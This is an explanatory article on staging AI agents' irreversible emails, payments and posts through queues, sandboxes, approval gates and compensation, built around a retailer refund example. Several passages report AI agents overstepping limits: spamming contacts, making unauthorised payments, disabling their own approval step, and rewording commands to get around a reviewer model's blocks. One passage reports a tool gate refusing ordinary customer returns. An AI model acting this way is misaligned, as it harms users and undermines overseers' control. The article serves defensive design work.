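# Staging irreversible messages, payments and publications by AI agents

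## Why can a small trial of an agent's messages, payments or posts already do lasting harm?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as an email account, a payment service or a publishing system. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) use the term only for systems that execute multi-step plans with observable side effects, which excludes chatbots that only answer questions. Some side effects stay inside the operator's own files and databases. Outward-facing actions, such as sending a message, moving money or publishing a web page, affect people or systems that the operator does not control. An agent can perform thousands of these actions in an afternoon, so the obvious precaution is to run a small part of the job first and check the result before running the rest.

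Staging means carrying out a job in steps of growing exposure, with a check before each step. Engineers call the small first step a canary, after the birds that miners carried underground because gas overcame the birds before it overcame people.

### What makes a canary cheap in software

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on releasing new versions of online services, describes how engineers send a small share of real traffic to the new version, called the canary, and leave the rest on the old one as a control. They compare the two error rates, and if the canary's differs too much from the control's, they pause the release and roll it back. Testing beforehand cannot replace this, because a test environment never matches the live service completely and some defects appear only under real use.

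The chapter gives the example of a new version that fails 20% of the requests it receives. If it is released to 5% of traffic, 1% of all requests fail, compared with 20% if it is released to everyone. The damage is proportional to the traffic exposed and stops growing when the release is rolled back. Little of the damage lasts, because a visitor who got an error page can reload it and get the old version.

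In that calculation, the canary keeps the fault from spreading and the rollback puts the exposed 5% back where they were. A canary can still limit the spread of outward-facing actions, but most of their effects cannot be rolled back. If an agent stops after sending 400 emails, those emails stay in the recipients' inboxes. *Revisable by Design* points out that a better planner cannot unsend an email. Zhai and colleagues also state a formal proposition that the cost of repairing a completed action depends on the kind of action and that no algorithm can remove it. The proof follows almost directly from their definitions, so the proposition is useful mainly for showing where improvement can come from, which is different tools or a plan that puts the irreversible steps later. *Authority at Commit Time* (2026), a proposal for controlling when an agent's actions take effect, makes the same point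 about record-keeping. Later log entries can record an external effect or compensate for it, but they cannot undo it.

### The retailer

Suppose a retailer owes refunds to 40,000 customers, averaging $25 each and totaling $1 million. Its agent must email every customer, pay the refunds and post a public notice explaining them. No one at the company knows that 800 of the customer records (2%) lack a currency field. The agent has to assume a currency for those customers, so both the amount in the email and the payment can be wrong. A customer owed 3,000 yen, about $20, might receive $3,000.

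The agent tries the job on 400 customers first. On average, eight of them will have the faulty record. Eight failed requests on a website would hardly be noticed, but here eight customers now have a wrong figure in writing from the company, and some may also have received the money.

### Reversible, compensable, irreversible

Several papers from 2026 sort agents' actions by what their author can do afterwards. Zhai and colleagues set aside actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, and divide the others into three classes:

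- A reversible action has an exact inverse. The agent creates a file and can delete it again.
- A compensable action has no inverse, but a second action can bring about an acceptable state. Their examples are a correction sent after a mistaken email and a ticket cancelled for a fee.
- An irreversible action has no compensation, or only one at a prohibitive cost. They name a settled financial transaction and the deletion of unique data without a backup.

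*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinctions for agents that operate ordinary software through the screen. Its prototype labels irreversible steps in the rollback window so that users do not come to believe they can undo everything.

Compensating for an action does not fully undo it. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) describes compensation as a return to a coarser equivalence class, meaning that more states count as "the same" than before. A customer who receives a wrong sum and then a correction ends up with the right number, but also with two emails and some doubt about the second.

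The papers disagree about email, the most common outward-facing action. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable, while *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) classes it as irreversible, along with any post to a public channel. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) takes a middle position, treating drafting as fully reversible, notifying a customer or publishing as hard to reverse, and moving funds as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) are the strictest on disclosure. In *Can You Undo It?*, they class any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even where the sender can delete the stored message.

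Most of this disagreement comes from asking different questions. The question in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* is whether the system can restore the earlier state on its own, which it cannot do for a delivered email. Zhai and colleagues ask whether some later state would be good enough. Their question is more useful to someone planning a bulk job, provided it includes the expense and effort of reaching that state. By that standard, an action is irreversible when its author can neither undo it nor make up for the harm with acceptable expense and effort. The content of a message then matters more than the channel. The sender can usually make up for an email with a wrong sum, but not for one that shows one customer another customer's bank details.

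Waghmare and Sufi's test for the reversible class settles many doubtful cases. Exact restoration requires a full record of the earlier state, the authority to write that state back without anyone else's help, and an assurance that no outside party has seen, received or acted on the change. Their test and the price criterion together sort six everyday actions as follows.

| Action | Class | What decides it |
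|---|---|---|
| The agent saves an email as a draft | Reversible | The operator can delete the draft, and nobody outside has seen it |
| The agent edits a customer's record, and the system notifies the customer automatically | Reversible for the record, compensable for the notice | A saved copy restores the record, but the customer has still read the notice |
| An email goes to a wrong address and bounces | Usually reversible | No person received it, though an outside server may have taken in the text |
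| A customer reads an email that names the wrong sum | Compensable | A correction works if it arrives before the customer relies on the figure |
| A refund of the wrong amount settles | Compensable if too small, irreversible if too large | The retailer can pay a shortfall, but only the recipient or an outside process can return an excess |
| The agent publishes a notice and deletes it a minute later | Irreversible if the content was sensitive and anyone saw it | Deletion removes the page and leaves readers' knowledge and copies alone |

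Whether a bounced email counts as reversible can depend on when the receiving server rejects it. If the server refuses the address before accepting the text, nothing has leaked, and the agent can write again to the right address. If the server accepts the message and returns it later, an outside system has handled the content, so the action was not reversible under a strict reading of the third condition. It is worse if the wrong address belongs to a stranger, because the email doesn't bounce and the stranger can read it.

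Waghmare and Sufi's classification has a gap here, because it rates such an edit by whether the record is recoverable and treats the automatic notice as incidental. They concede that a reviewer who counted every notification would rate the edit higher. Similar choices affected the ratings in their own review. Sufi rated 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches. The ratings matched the draft labels for 75 tools and were higher for 67, partly because of assumptions about outside observers. A review by one person working with AI suggestions is weak evidence about which labels are right, but it is decent evidence that a fixed label per tool is not enough and that an operator has to check what a particular message contains and who gets it.

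### Money gone, information known, trust spent

Lasting effects come in different kinds, and a small trial limits some of them much better than others.

A small trial caps the money at risk only if the amounts are right. Money seems the easiest harm to cap, since 400 refunds at $25 come to only $10,000. On 6 February 2026, the South Korean cryptocurrency exchange Bithumb meant to pay 249 people promotional rewards totalling about 620,000 won, a little over $400, according to Financial News (2026). An employee (no AI agent was involved) entered the unit as bitcoin instead of won. The exchange credited 620,000 bitcoins, worth about $44 billion according to The Standard's *Crypto firm accidentally sends 44 billion in bitcoins to users*. The job had as few recipients as a canary trial, since 249 people would be 0.6% of the retailer's list.

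Bithumb restricted trading and withdrawals for 695 affected customers within 35 minutes and soon reported that it had recovered 99.7% of the coins. The Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb's Mistaken Bitcoin Payout Sparks Controversy Over 'Book Entry' Trades* explained that the coins were book entries, numbers on the exchange's own ledger, which probably accounts for most of the recovery. A retailer paying into accounts at other banks would not have this advantage.

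Recovering the rest was slow and expensive. Staff contacted the customers who had sold their coins one by one to persuade them to return the proceeds. Four refused, and Bithumb sued them in March. 홍 (2026), in *빗썸, 비트코인 오지급 반환소송 3연승…남은 5억원 소송도 주목*, reported on 4 November that the exchange had won three of the cases at first instance, for about 5 million, 194 million and 14.8 million won, while the largest, for about 500 million won, still awaited judgment. The selling had also distorted prices on the exchange. Lee (2026), in *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation*, put the compensation to users at about 2.5 billion won, some four thousand times the sum Bithumb had meant to give away. The retailer's currency fault is of the same type, so the agent could pay the 800 customers far more than the $20,000 or so they are due.

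The harm from releasing information need not grow with the number of people who receive it. In November 2025, a configuration error at the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's official forecaster, made the economic forecast that accompanies the budget accessible online before the finance minister's speech. Server logs in *Early access to OBR Economic and Fiscal Outlook* (2026), an analysis by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), show the first full download at 11:35. When the news agency Reuters published figures from the document six minutes later, there had been 13 downloads, two of them automatic previews in messaging apps. The total later reached at least 24,701, and storage servers around the world delivered 1,869 further full copies after the web developer had renamed the file. A trial limited to 13 downloads would have seemed very cautious, but it would not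 have kept the forecast secret.

An agent can also disclose data without appearing to send anything. *Authority at Commit Time* counts a search request or a nominally read-only tool call as an external effect if it carries confidential data out of the organisation, since nobody can take the data back.

The third kind of loss is people's time and trust. PoliticsHome's *Budget Leak Was Worst Error In The OBR's History, Says Investigation* quotes the investigation's finding that the early forecast had "inflicted heavy damage on the OBR's reputation". The retailer's losses are smaller and harder to see. Each of the eight customers in the trial has to work out which figure is right, and perhaps phone someone. Correcting the mistake also requires trust that the mistake has just reduced, because an unexpected email asking a customer to send money back looks much like fraud. If one of the eight posts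 a screenshot, customers outside the trial will start to doubt the genuine refund emails they receive a week later.

### The order of exposure

According to *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents*, when a system can record an effect but not restore it, the system can either withhold the action until it is safe to release or compensate afterwards. *Cordon* (2026), a transaction system for agents, separates local changes, which it can roll back, from external effects, which someone must delay, audit or compensate for. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) notes that payments and messages often have no literal undo because the agent does not own them. Only 27 of the 435 works in its survey expose any rollback mechanism.

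That argues for finding as many faults as possible while an action can still be withheld, and for letting outsiders in late and a few at a time. For the retailer the order runs:

1. Held action. The agent prepares the emails, the payment orders and the notice in full, and they wait in a queue until someone or something releases them. Critics of Bithumb pointed out that it had no second approval of this sort.
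2. Sandbox account. The agent runs the job on a copy of the email or payment service, where messages reach nobody and the money is not real.
3. Recipients the sender controls. Real emails travel through real mail systems to a seed list, a set of addresses that belong to the retailer.
4. Trivial real payment. A penny payment, a real transfer of a trivial sum, checks a route or an account before a large one follows.
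5. First batch. The first customers receive the real email and the real refund.
6. Everyone.

The public notice fits this order least well, because anyone who can read a page can also forward it. The currency fault can go undetected in any of the first four steps if the retailer runs them on tidy, complete records, because the fault is in the data of 800 particular customers.

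## Can an action be prepared in full and held before it reaches anyone?

Most outward-facing actions can be prepared in full and held before they reach anyone. The operator puts a queue between the agent and the outside service. When the agent calls its "send" tool, the tool adds the message to the queue, and the mail server receives nothing yet. Nobody is exposed to the action while it is held, and the queue can hold the whole job, whereas a trial on 400 customers reaches those customers and covers only part of the job.

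### From "send" to a queue

For the retailer's refunds, a hold would go as follows:

1. The agent works through all 40,000 customers and calls its email and payment tools for each one. The tools answer "queued" instead of "sent".
2. Every call leaves an entry with the recipient, the exact text or amount, and a reference to the customer record behind it.
3. When the agent has finished, the queue stops accepting changes and a program checks all the entries together.
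4. A person or another program releases the entries, returns some of them for correction, or discards the whole batch.
5. The bank and the mail server carry out whatever came through. From here on the hold protects nobody.

Checking the entries together can reveal errors that aren't visible in any single entry. The retailer expects to pay out $1 million. If all 800 customers without a currency field were due 3,000 yen and the agent assumed dollars, the payment orders would total about $3.4 million, and anyone who compared the two totals would stop the job. The total is less useful if the agent wrongly assumes yen. If those 800 customers were due $25 each and got 25 yen (about 17 cents), the total would fall by only 2%. The program should therefore also list the smallest and largest payments, and every entry whose record lacks a field.

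Holding actions in a queue suits bulk jobs because their entries mostly don't depend on one another. An agent negotiating with a supplier cannot write its second email until the supplier answers the first, so the queue can hold only one message of that conversation at a time. Even the retailer's job has some dependencies, since an email announcing that a refund has arrived should stay in the queue until the bank confirms the payment.

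A case from early 2026 shows what can happen without a queue. Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, had set up OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that works as a personal assistant, to send him a news digest at 5:30 every morning. He then gave it access to Apple's iMessage. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (4 February 2026) reported that the agent sent Boyd and his wife more than 500 messages and also wrote to random contacts. The longer version of the report, The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents*, gives no cause for the messages and mentions no approval step between the agent and the recipients.

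A limit of, say, five unapproved messages an hour would have held nearly all of those messages in the queue without checking their content. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Bloomberg that the main security breaches come from users who don't read the guidelines, and that the project is for technically skilled people who understand the risks. But Boyd writes software for a living, so his case suggests that the limit should be on by default.

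### What Cordon requires before it releases anything

*Cordon*, the transaction system for agents, turns this procedure into a general rule. It operates at the point where an agent's tool calls take effect. Cordon puts file changes into a shadow copy of the workspace, which the agent can read and build on as if it were the real one. It puts outward-facing actions into an "effect outbox". Each entry records the action's destination and content, the earlier results the agent used to produce it, its authorisation status, and whether it has gone out.

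The rule for letting a task take effect ("commit") is

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C_t) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

Here T is the whole task, E its external effects, and W and D its writes and deletions. C_t covers what the user wants, what authority the agent has, and what the system's policy allows at time t. A task may commit only if it satisfies C_t, all its external effects are still waiting in the outbox, and Cordon can still restore the local files. If the agent has already sent one of the emails by another route, the second condition fails.

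The subscript t matters for any batch that waits a while, because an entry that was correct when the agent wrote it can become wrong before release. Suppose the retailer's agent prepares the refunds on Monday, and on Tuesday a customer phones and gets her refund from a member of staff. When the manager releases the batch on Wednesday, the customer would be paid twice, so the check has to run again at release.

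Cordon evaluates whole tasks because steps that are harmless on their own can cause harm together. In the developers' example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs containing an API key (a password that programs use), summarises them, and prepares a message for the team's chat channel. Each step is routine, but the message could expose the key. Cordon records which result came from which, so it can connect the message to the key even if the summary has reworded everything around it.

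If validation fails, Cordon aborts the task without anyone outside noticing. It discards the shadow copy, cancels the entries still pending in the outbox and keeps a record for audit.

A crash partway through a release is harder to handle, for example when 17,000 of the 40,000 refunds have gone to the bank. Cordon gives every entry an idempotency key, a unique label that lets software recognise a repeated request. After a restart, pending entries are still pending. Cordon resends an entry marked as dispatched only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed, and otherwise moves it into an audit or compensation state. Some customers may therefore wait longer for their money, but the retailer is unlikely to pay them twice.

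The developers tested Cordon on 45 tasks, one for each combination of nine kinds of existing defence and five kinds of risk. The tasks came from coding, customer support, office work and similar fields, and the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran them all. With no protection, the agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Stand-ins for existing defences, such as sandboxes and output filters, stopped 14 of these actions, detected 5 after the event and missed 26. Cordon intercepted all 45 before they happened.

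Cordon's perfect score is less impressive because its developers designed the tasks around the gap the system fills. The five risks were writes to sensitive files, the same writes made through a command, two ways of leaking secrets, and mass deletion. None was a bulk mailing or a payment run. The deletion task comes closest. In it, a cleanup command stays inside a folder it may change, but Cordon blocks it because the number of deletions exceeds a threshold. A similar threshold would have caught Boyd's 500 messages, but not the retailer's currency problem, where the number of payments is exactly as planned. To catch that, someone would have to write a policy requiring every amount to come from a record that includes a currency, since "valid" only means that an action satisfies the existing policy.

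Holding actions adds little delay. When a scripted approver said yes to every request, the average task took 31.35 seconds instead of 25.55. When it rejected risky requests, tasks finished slightly faster than with no protection, because the agent stopped early. On two standard benchmarks of harmless work, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it (90.0% with and 87.5% without on one, 100% in both cases on the other). For the retailer, nearly all the extra burden would be the reviewers' time.

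Cordon's guarantees cover only what passes through it. A plugin it doesn't support, or a browser already logged in to the company's webmail, lets the agent bypass the queue. It is probably safest to give only the queue the mail password and bank credentials.

### Holds that people already use

Ordinary email and payment services have had holds for decades, and they differ mainly in what happens when everyone forgets about them.

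| Form | How long it lasts | What ends it | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email draft | Indefinitely | Someone sends or deletes it | Nothing goes out |
| Delayed sending ("undo send") | Usually seconds or minutes; Gmail offers 5 to 30 seconds | The timer runs out, or the sender cancels | The email goes out |
| Scheduled sending | Until the chosen date and time | The clock, or the sender cancels | The email goes out |
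| Card authorisation before capture | Often about a week for online purchases, longer for hotels and car hire | The merchant collects or cancels, or the authorisation expires | The merchant gets no money |
| Payment file awaiting approval | Until the bank's deadline for the file | An authorised employee approves or rejects it | The bank normally doesn't pay |

Drafts and unapproved payment files fail safe because nothing happens until someone acts, whereas delayed and scheduled emails go out unless someone stops them. A 30-second delay helps a person who notices a typo just after clicking "send". Nobody can review 40,000 emails in that time, though an automatic check could. An operator who relies on a timer needs a delay longer than the check takes and a stop button that works on the whole batch.

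Card purchases have two steps, authorisation and capture. At authorisation, the customer's bank confirms that the money is there and reserves it. The merchant collects it at capture, often when the goods leave the warehouse. If the merchant cancels before capture, the customer never pays. The hold still affects the customer, who may see a pending charge and has less to spend until it clears. It also doesn't suit the retailer's case, because it reserves customers' money and the retailer is paying customers.

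An agent can prepare a payment file and upload it to the company's bank, where it waits until an employee with separate authority approves it. Emails can wait as drafts, or as a campaign that nobody has started. Publications can also be held, for example as an unpublished page on a website or in the staging queue of npm, a registry for JavaScript packages.

### Why compensation is no substitute

The main alternative is to act at once and repair the damage afterwards. Database researchers described one way to do this, the saga, in 1987. The system splits a long job into small steps and pairs each with an operation that reverses it, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". If a step fails, the system runs the reversing operations for the steps already completed.

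SagaLLM, a framework from 2025, applies the idea to agents. A language model drafts a plan, a person validates it, and the model turns it into code with a compensating operation for every step. If a step fails, the code runs those operations in reverse order. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) moved recovery out of the plan and into software that logs each tool call as it happens. After a failure, the software retries the call, then looks for an alternative. If both fail, it compensates for the logged calls, starting with the latest.

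Neither RAC nor SagaLLM is reliable yet, even at reversing bookings. In one test, the agent had to book flights for three people, the third booking always failed, and the agent had to cancel the first two. RAC managed this in two runs out of three and SagaLLM in one, while two agents without special recovery software never did. With a stronger model, GPT-5.4, all four failed every time. The ranking means little with three runs each, especially since Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's code to make it work. The low scores are more informative, because every booking had a matching "cancel" tool.

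In another test, Perera and colleagues removed SagaLLM's limits, and it replanned in a loop, running about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it stopped. If each compensation had been a correction email, the system would have sent about 34,000 unnecessary emails while trying to repair the original error.

Messages raise two further problems. First, a recovery system usually starts when a tool reports an error, but an email with the wrong sum is delivered normally, and the mail server reports success. RAC can also look for errors of meaning, but only if the operator has described them in advance. Second, RAC treats a tool as having no side effects if it can find no compensating action for it. An email tool has no "unsend", so RAC could handle 40,000 sent emails as though they had changed nothing. Perera and colleagues call this a simplifying assumption and accept that compensation adds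 nothing for a tool whose effects cannot be reversed.

A developer could register "send correction" as the compensating action for "send email". The log would then look complete, but the recipient would still have read the first email. A customer who learned on Monday that $3,000 was coming may have paid a deposit on Tuesday. A correction on Wednesday gives her the right figure, but neither it nor an apology returns the deposit. A correction can't help the customer whose bank details went to a stranger, because the details were accurate. Compensation is still worth preparing for mistakes that get past the hold.

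### Who releases the held action?

The agent could decide when to stop and ask. Many products work partly this way. The developer gives the agent a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when it must get the user's approval, for example before a purchase. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), the model's safety report, compares four models with and without such a policy. The tests used realistic office software with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and confusing permissions meant to provoke mistakes.

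| Model | Unauthorised transactions, without → with policy | Unauthorised outside messages, without → with policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% → 5.3% | 15.6% → 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% → 4.6% | 10.6% → 6.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% → 7.4% | 12.9% → 8.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% → 4.3% | 1.7% → 1.4% |

These percentages count bad outcomes, not how often a model asked. A model can also do well by understanding the task better, which probably explains much of Astra's lead in the runs without a policy. The instruction to ask removed most of the older models' unauthorised payments and a smaller share of their messages. It helped Astra less. Because the tests were deliberately difficult, the 4.3% rate can't be applied directly to 40,000 refunds, but it is too high for the instruction to be the only safeguard against unauthorised payments.

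In a test by OpenAI, unintended outcomes were 74.7% less frequent with Astra than with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Extra confirmation and automated review improved Astra's result further.

The same OpenAI report includes results from Britain's AI Security Institute that come closest to measuring how often an agent asks for permission. The institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in which every system was simulated but internet access seemed to be open. Astra often (81%) tried to ask the user for permission before certain actions. It sometimes (27%) went ahead after receiving only automated messages, and in some of those cases Astra had identified the messages as automated in its reasoning. Hacking exercises differ greatly from refund emails, but the weakness would be the same in both, because asking a question does not stop the action unless something outside the agent waits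 for the answer. A queue does this by holding the entry while the question is unanswered.

An agent may recognise that an action is out of bounds and still take it. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude Mythos 5 model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that analysis of the model's internal activity indicated the model was aware that these actions were transgressive.

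An agent may switch off the approval step itself. OpenAI replayed about 54,000 of its employees' past coding tasks with Astra in a simulation and flagged 34 responses as serious misbehaviour. In one, the user had asked for an hourly helper that would watch for failing code checks, fix them and merge the fixes. Astra gave the helper every available permission in the chat, code and task systems, turned off approval of individual actions, and scheduled it to run. Such cases are rare, but they are a good reason to keep the approval setting where the agent can't change it.

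#### A table of tools as the gatekeeper

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that, instead of relying on the agent's judgement, looks up each tool in a table that a person has written for that field of work. An action scores close to 1 if it has an exact inverse, somewhat less if the agent can partly repair it, and 0 if it has an external side effect. A chain of actions gets the score of its lowest-scoring action, and the gate refuses anything below 0.80.

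Kang and colleagues tested the gate with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They measured task success, not harm prevented. Success rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and setting. The small model Qwen3-8B improved from 0.351 to 0.462 on airline tasks, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213 in the shop, where the gate blocked 150 of its attempts to process a return. Customers often want returns, which the gate classifies as external side effects.

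It is unclear whether the scoring caused the gains. With a stripped-down table that made the gate refuse nearly every change, airline success rose by 0.087, about the same as the 0.080 with the full table. Kang and colleagues conclude that the results do not establish a benefit beyond cautious refusal.

The gate would block all 40,000 of the retailer's emails because each one is an external side effect. The score of 0 is defensible, but an irreversible action that the company wants should go into the queue rather than be blocked. The table is therefore more useful for deciding which actions to hold than which to forbid.

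#### A second model or a second person

OpenAI's coding product has a feature called Auto-review, which uses a separate model to judge certain commands and can block them. When Auto-review blocked a command, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of test runs, mostly by submitting something similar, while Astra never did. OpenAI also edited work logs so that an action was no longer allowed, then tested the reviewer on 30 examples in each of six categories. The reviewer generally performed well, but did somewhat less well when it was unclear whether the user had given permission.

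A second model reviewing one email at a time would probably have trouble catching the retailer's fault, because "Your refund of $3,000 is on its way" is a normal sentence. It looks suspicious only to a reviewer who knows that the average refund is $25 or can see that the record has no currency. The reviewer therefore needs the batch totals and source records as well as the message.

For a job of this size, a person who didn't write the agent's instructions should make the final decision, because the writer is likely to repeat any mistaken assumption behind them. Bithumb had no such second approval when it credited bitcoin instead of won. The approval should also cover only one exact version of the batch and expire after a limited time. Cordon ties each approval to a particular task, action, destination and time window, so an agent that edits an email after approval has to ask again.

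The person also needs more choices than yes and no. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. The retailer could narrow the batch by releasing the 39,200 entries with complete records and holding the other 800, then modify those once staff have found the currencies in the order history. Tallam has tested the design's decision-making part but has not yet tested the full system on a live agent benchmark.

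### What a signed mandate records

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records approval for a purchase in cryptographically signed documents called mandates, so any later change is detectable. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent is buying, and a linked Payment Mandate covers paying for it. Each has an open and a closed stage. An open Checkout Mandate contains the user's goals and limits before the basket is settled, and a closed one authorises a specific, final checkout. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* adds a receipt for each mandate and describes how the parties can use the mandates and receipts as evidence in a dispute.

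A closed mandate works as a held action if a person checks the basket before signing. An earlier version of AP2 had a "Cart Mandate", which recorded the user's explicit approval of the exact items. The newer description of a closed mandate allows either the user or the agent to give the authorisation. When the agent gives it, the user decides only the limits in the open mandate, and any unwanted purchase within those limits goes through.

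Mandates also have no effect on purchases made outside the protocol. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. It can do this because the shop accepts an access token, a standing permission that the user may have granted weeks earlier and that doesn't record that day's instruction. The shop, the payment service and the agent's provider may all have accurate records, but none of those records links the charge to the task.

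Aashis Luitel wants the provider to translate each request into limits that other companies can enforce, and the user to approve the translation before the agent starts. He also wants a check before every action, the requirement that would have stopped the shirt order.

A signature proves that someone authorised an amount, but not that the amount was right, so 800 wrong refunds could all carry valid signatures. The signatures may help to settle who is liable for an agent's payments, but they don't stop the money from leaving the account. AP2 is also built around purchases, and its earlier version listed bank transfers from payer to recipient, the kind the retailer would use, as a future addition.

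### Does anyone read a queue of 40,000?

One objection to holding actions for approval is that people approve long queues without reading them, so the hold mostly produces a record of who clicked approve. Reading 40,000 emails at ten seconds each would take 111 hours. No manager is going to do that, and a manager who has approved the last thirty batches without finding anything wrong may not open the next one.

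Several approvers are not necessarily better than one. In August 2020, Citibank meant to pass on about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon but sent them nearly $900 million, most of it the bank's own money. Three people approved the transfer, as the bank's procedure required. They believed that one setting on the screen would keep the loan principal inside the bank, but three settings were needed. The software warned the approvers that funds would leave the bank, but it didn't show how much, and the interest was supposed to leave anyway. Some of the lenders kept about $500 million until an appeals court ruled for Citibank in 2022.

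The sceptic is right that reviewers can't be expected to read every entry, so they shouldn't be asked to. A program can compare all 40,000 entries with the records in seconds and give the reviewer a one-page summary showing the number of recipients, the total in each currency next to the expected total, the ten largest and ten smallest payments, and any entries with missing data. Such a summary would have helped the Citibank approvers by showing the amount about to leave the bank.

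Reading a random sample helps catch faults that no one thought to program a check for. If 2% of the emails are wrong, a sample of 50 contains no wrong ones about 36% of the time. A sample of 400 almost always contains at least one (the chance of missing them all is about 1 in 3,000) and takes a little over an hour to read. The retailer's trial also used 400 emails, but when the sample is read before sending, the eight customers with wrong figures never see them. The reader has to recognise the fault, which is much easier with the customer's order history beside the email.

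Reviewers probably also pay more attention when they get fewer requests. Kang and colleagues counted 1,745 refusals across their tests, many of them for ordinary returns and exchanges. If staff had been asked about each one, they would soon have learned to click yes. A reviewer has more reason to look when making one decision on a whole batch, with the exceptions listed, than when answering thousands of separate prompts. Kang and colleagues also built a version of their gate that asks the user and checks for agreement by searching recent messages for words of consent. They have not validated this search and warn in particular about negation in different languages.

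An operator can also measure whether reviewers are paying attention. Airport security does this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and recording which ones the screeners catch. The retailer could add ten fake entries with obvious errors and no recipient, and hold the batch until the reviewer has found most of them. The queue must then delete the fakes before release, which adds another step that could fail.

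Some evidence suggests that people can review in batches without simply agreeing. Sufi also reviewed agents' tools mostly in batches, and many of the final ratings were still stricter than the AI system's drafts. However, he was a researcher working on his own classification, and an employee hurrying to clear a batch of refunds has less reason to question the AI's proposals.

Someone reviewing a queue cannot catch some faults, because the entries show only what the agent intends to send. The mail service might garble the yen sign, or the bank might read the amount column differently from the agent. Those faults appear only when a real mail or payment system, or a good copy of one, processes the entries.

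## What does a test in a sandbox account show, and when is the sandbox not sealed?

Running the job in a sandbox account, on a copy of the email or payment service, can expose faults that don't show up when entries are only held in a queue. How much the test shows depends on which parts of the service the provider has replaced with imitations.

### Test keys and imitated banks

The payment company Stripe issues separate API keys for its sandboxes and for live mode, where money moves. Stripe's *Testing use cases* explains that a request with a test key returns the same kinds of record as a real one (a customer, a payment, a refund), but no bank or card network processes it. Test card numbers work only in a sandbox, and each produces a particular outcome, such as a successful payment or a declined card. A tester can also trigger a failed payout or a dispute.

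A sandbox test shows only the failures that someone has set up. A simulated rejection shows how the agent reacts when a bank refuses a payment, but not which of the retailer's 40,000 customers have closed their accounts. Stripe's identity-checking product performs no checks in a sandbox.

Test keys and live keys also give access to separate sets of records. The retailer can't have its agent make test payments to customers on the live list, so someone has to create test customers first. If the script that creates them fills in "USD" wherever the currency is missing, it fixes the fault before the test begins.

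### Messages that reach nobody

The simplest way to test email sending is with a capture sink, a mail server that accepts every message and delivers none. Mailpit, a free one, runs on the developer's own computer and displays each message it catches.

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measured what coding agents can accomplish under different permission settings. Two of its 599 test tasks involve sending mail. In the first, the agent submits a fixed message to a local capture sink, and the testers check the recipient, subject and text and confirm that nothing reached the public network. In the second, exactly one message has to arrive in a mailbox that the testers control, without being forwarded or reaching extra recipients. The second task can expose a fault that a sink would hide, because a sink records an address that looks like one person's as a single recipient even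 if it belongs to a group of 200.

Amazon's email service has a mailbox simulator, a set of special addresses that imitate recipients by accepting a message, bouncing it, reporting it as spam or sending an out-of-office reply. Twilio, which sends text messages for businesses, offers test credentials that check a request without sending or charging for anything. It also has special phone numbers that produce a chosen error.

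Testers also need addresses that belong to nobody, because an invented domain may have a real owner. *Reserved Top Level DNS Names* (Eastlake and Panitz, 1999) lists example.com, example.net and example.org as reserved for use in examples. IANA, which manages such reservations, does not let anyone register them. A published record also marks example.com as accepting no mail. Reserved addresses work best with a sink. If the retailer sent 40,000 emails to example.com through its live mail service, they would all fail, and mail providers might then treat the retailer as a spammer.

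| Test facility | What is real | What is imitated or missing | Faults that cannot appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment sandbox | The provider's interface and its checks on each request | Banks, card networks and money | A particular customer's bank rejecting the payment |
| Capture sink | The finished message and its handover to a mail server | Everything after the handover | Spam filtering, bounces, group addresses |
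| Mailbox simulator | The provider's sending system and delivery notices | The recipient | Filtering by the customer's mail provider, out-of-date addresses |
| Reserved domain | The format of the address | The mailbox | Anything that depends on successful delivery |
| Test credentials for text messages | The provider's checks on each request | Phone networks and handsets | Blocking by a phone company, a number that now belongs to someone else |

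None of these facilities produces a real person's reply. A tester can write a few replies, but probably won't think of one from a customer who says her husband has died and the account is closed.

A simulated service can also have faults of its own. *EmailBench* (2026), which tests agents on office email, uses a simulated mailbox whose message lists don't update while the agent works. An agent that moves a message and then checks the list may still see it in the old place. If the agent moves the message again, the tester can't easily tell whether the agent or the mailbox is at fault. A payment sandbox with the same defect couldn't test whether an agent checks for an earlier refund before paying.

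### The retailer's job in a sandbox

Suppose the retailer copies all 40,000 customer records into a test system. It replaces the bank details with test accounts and the email addresses with ones at example.com, and it sends the emails to a capture sink. The run could reveal these faults:

- Some emails greet the customer with the name of a template field instead of the customer's name.
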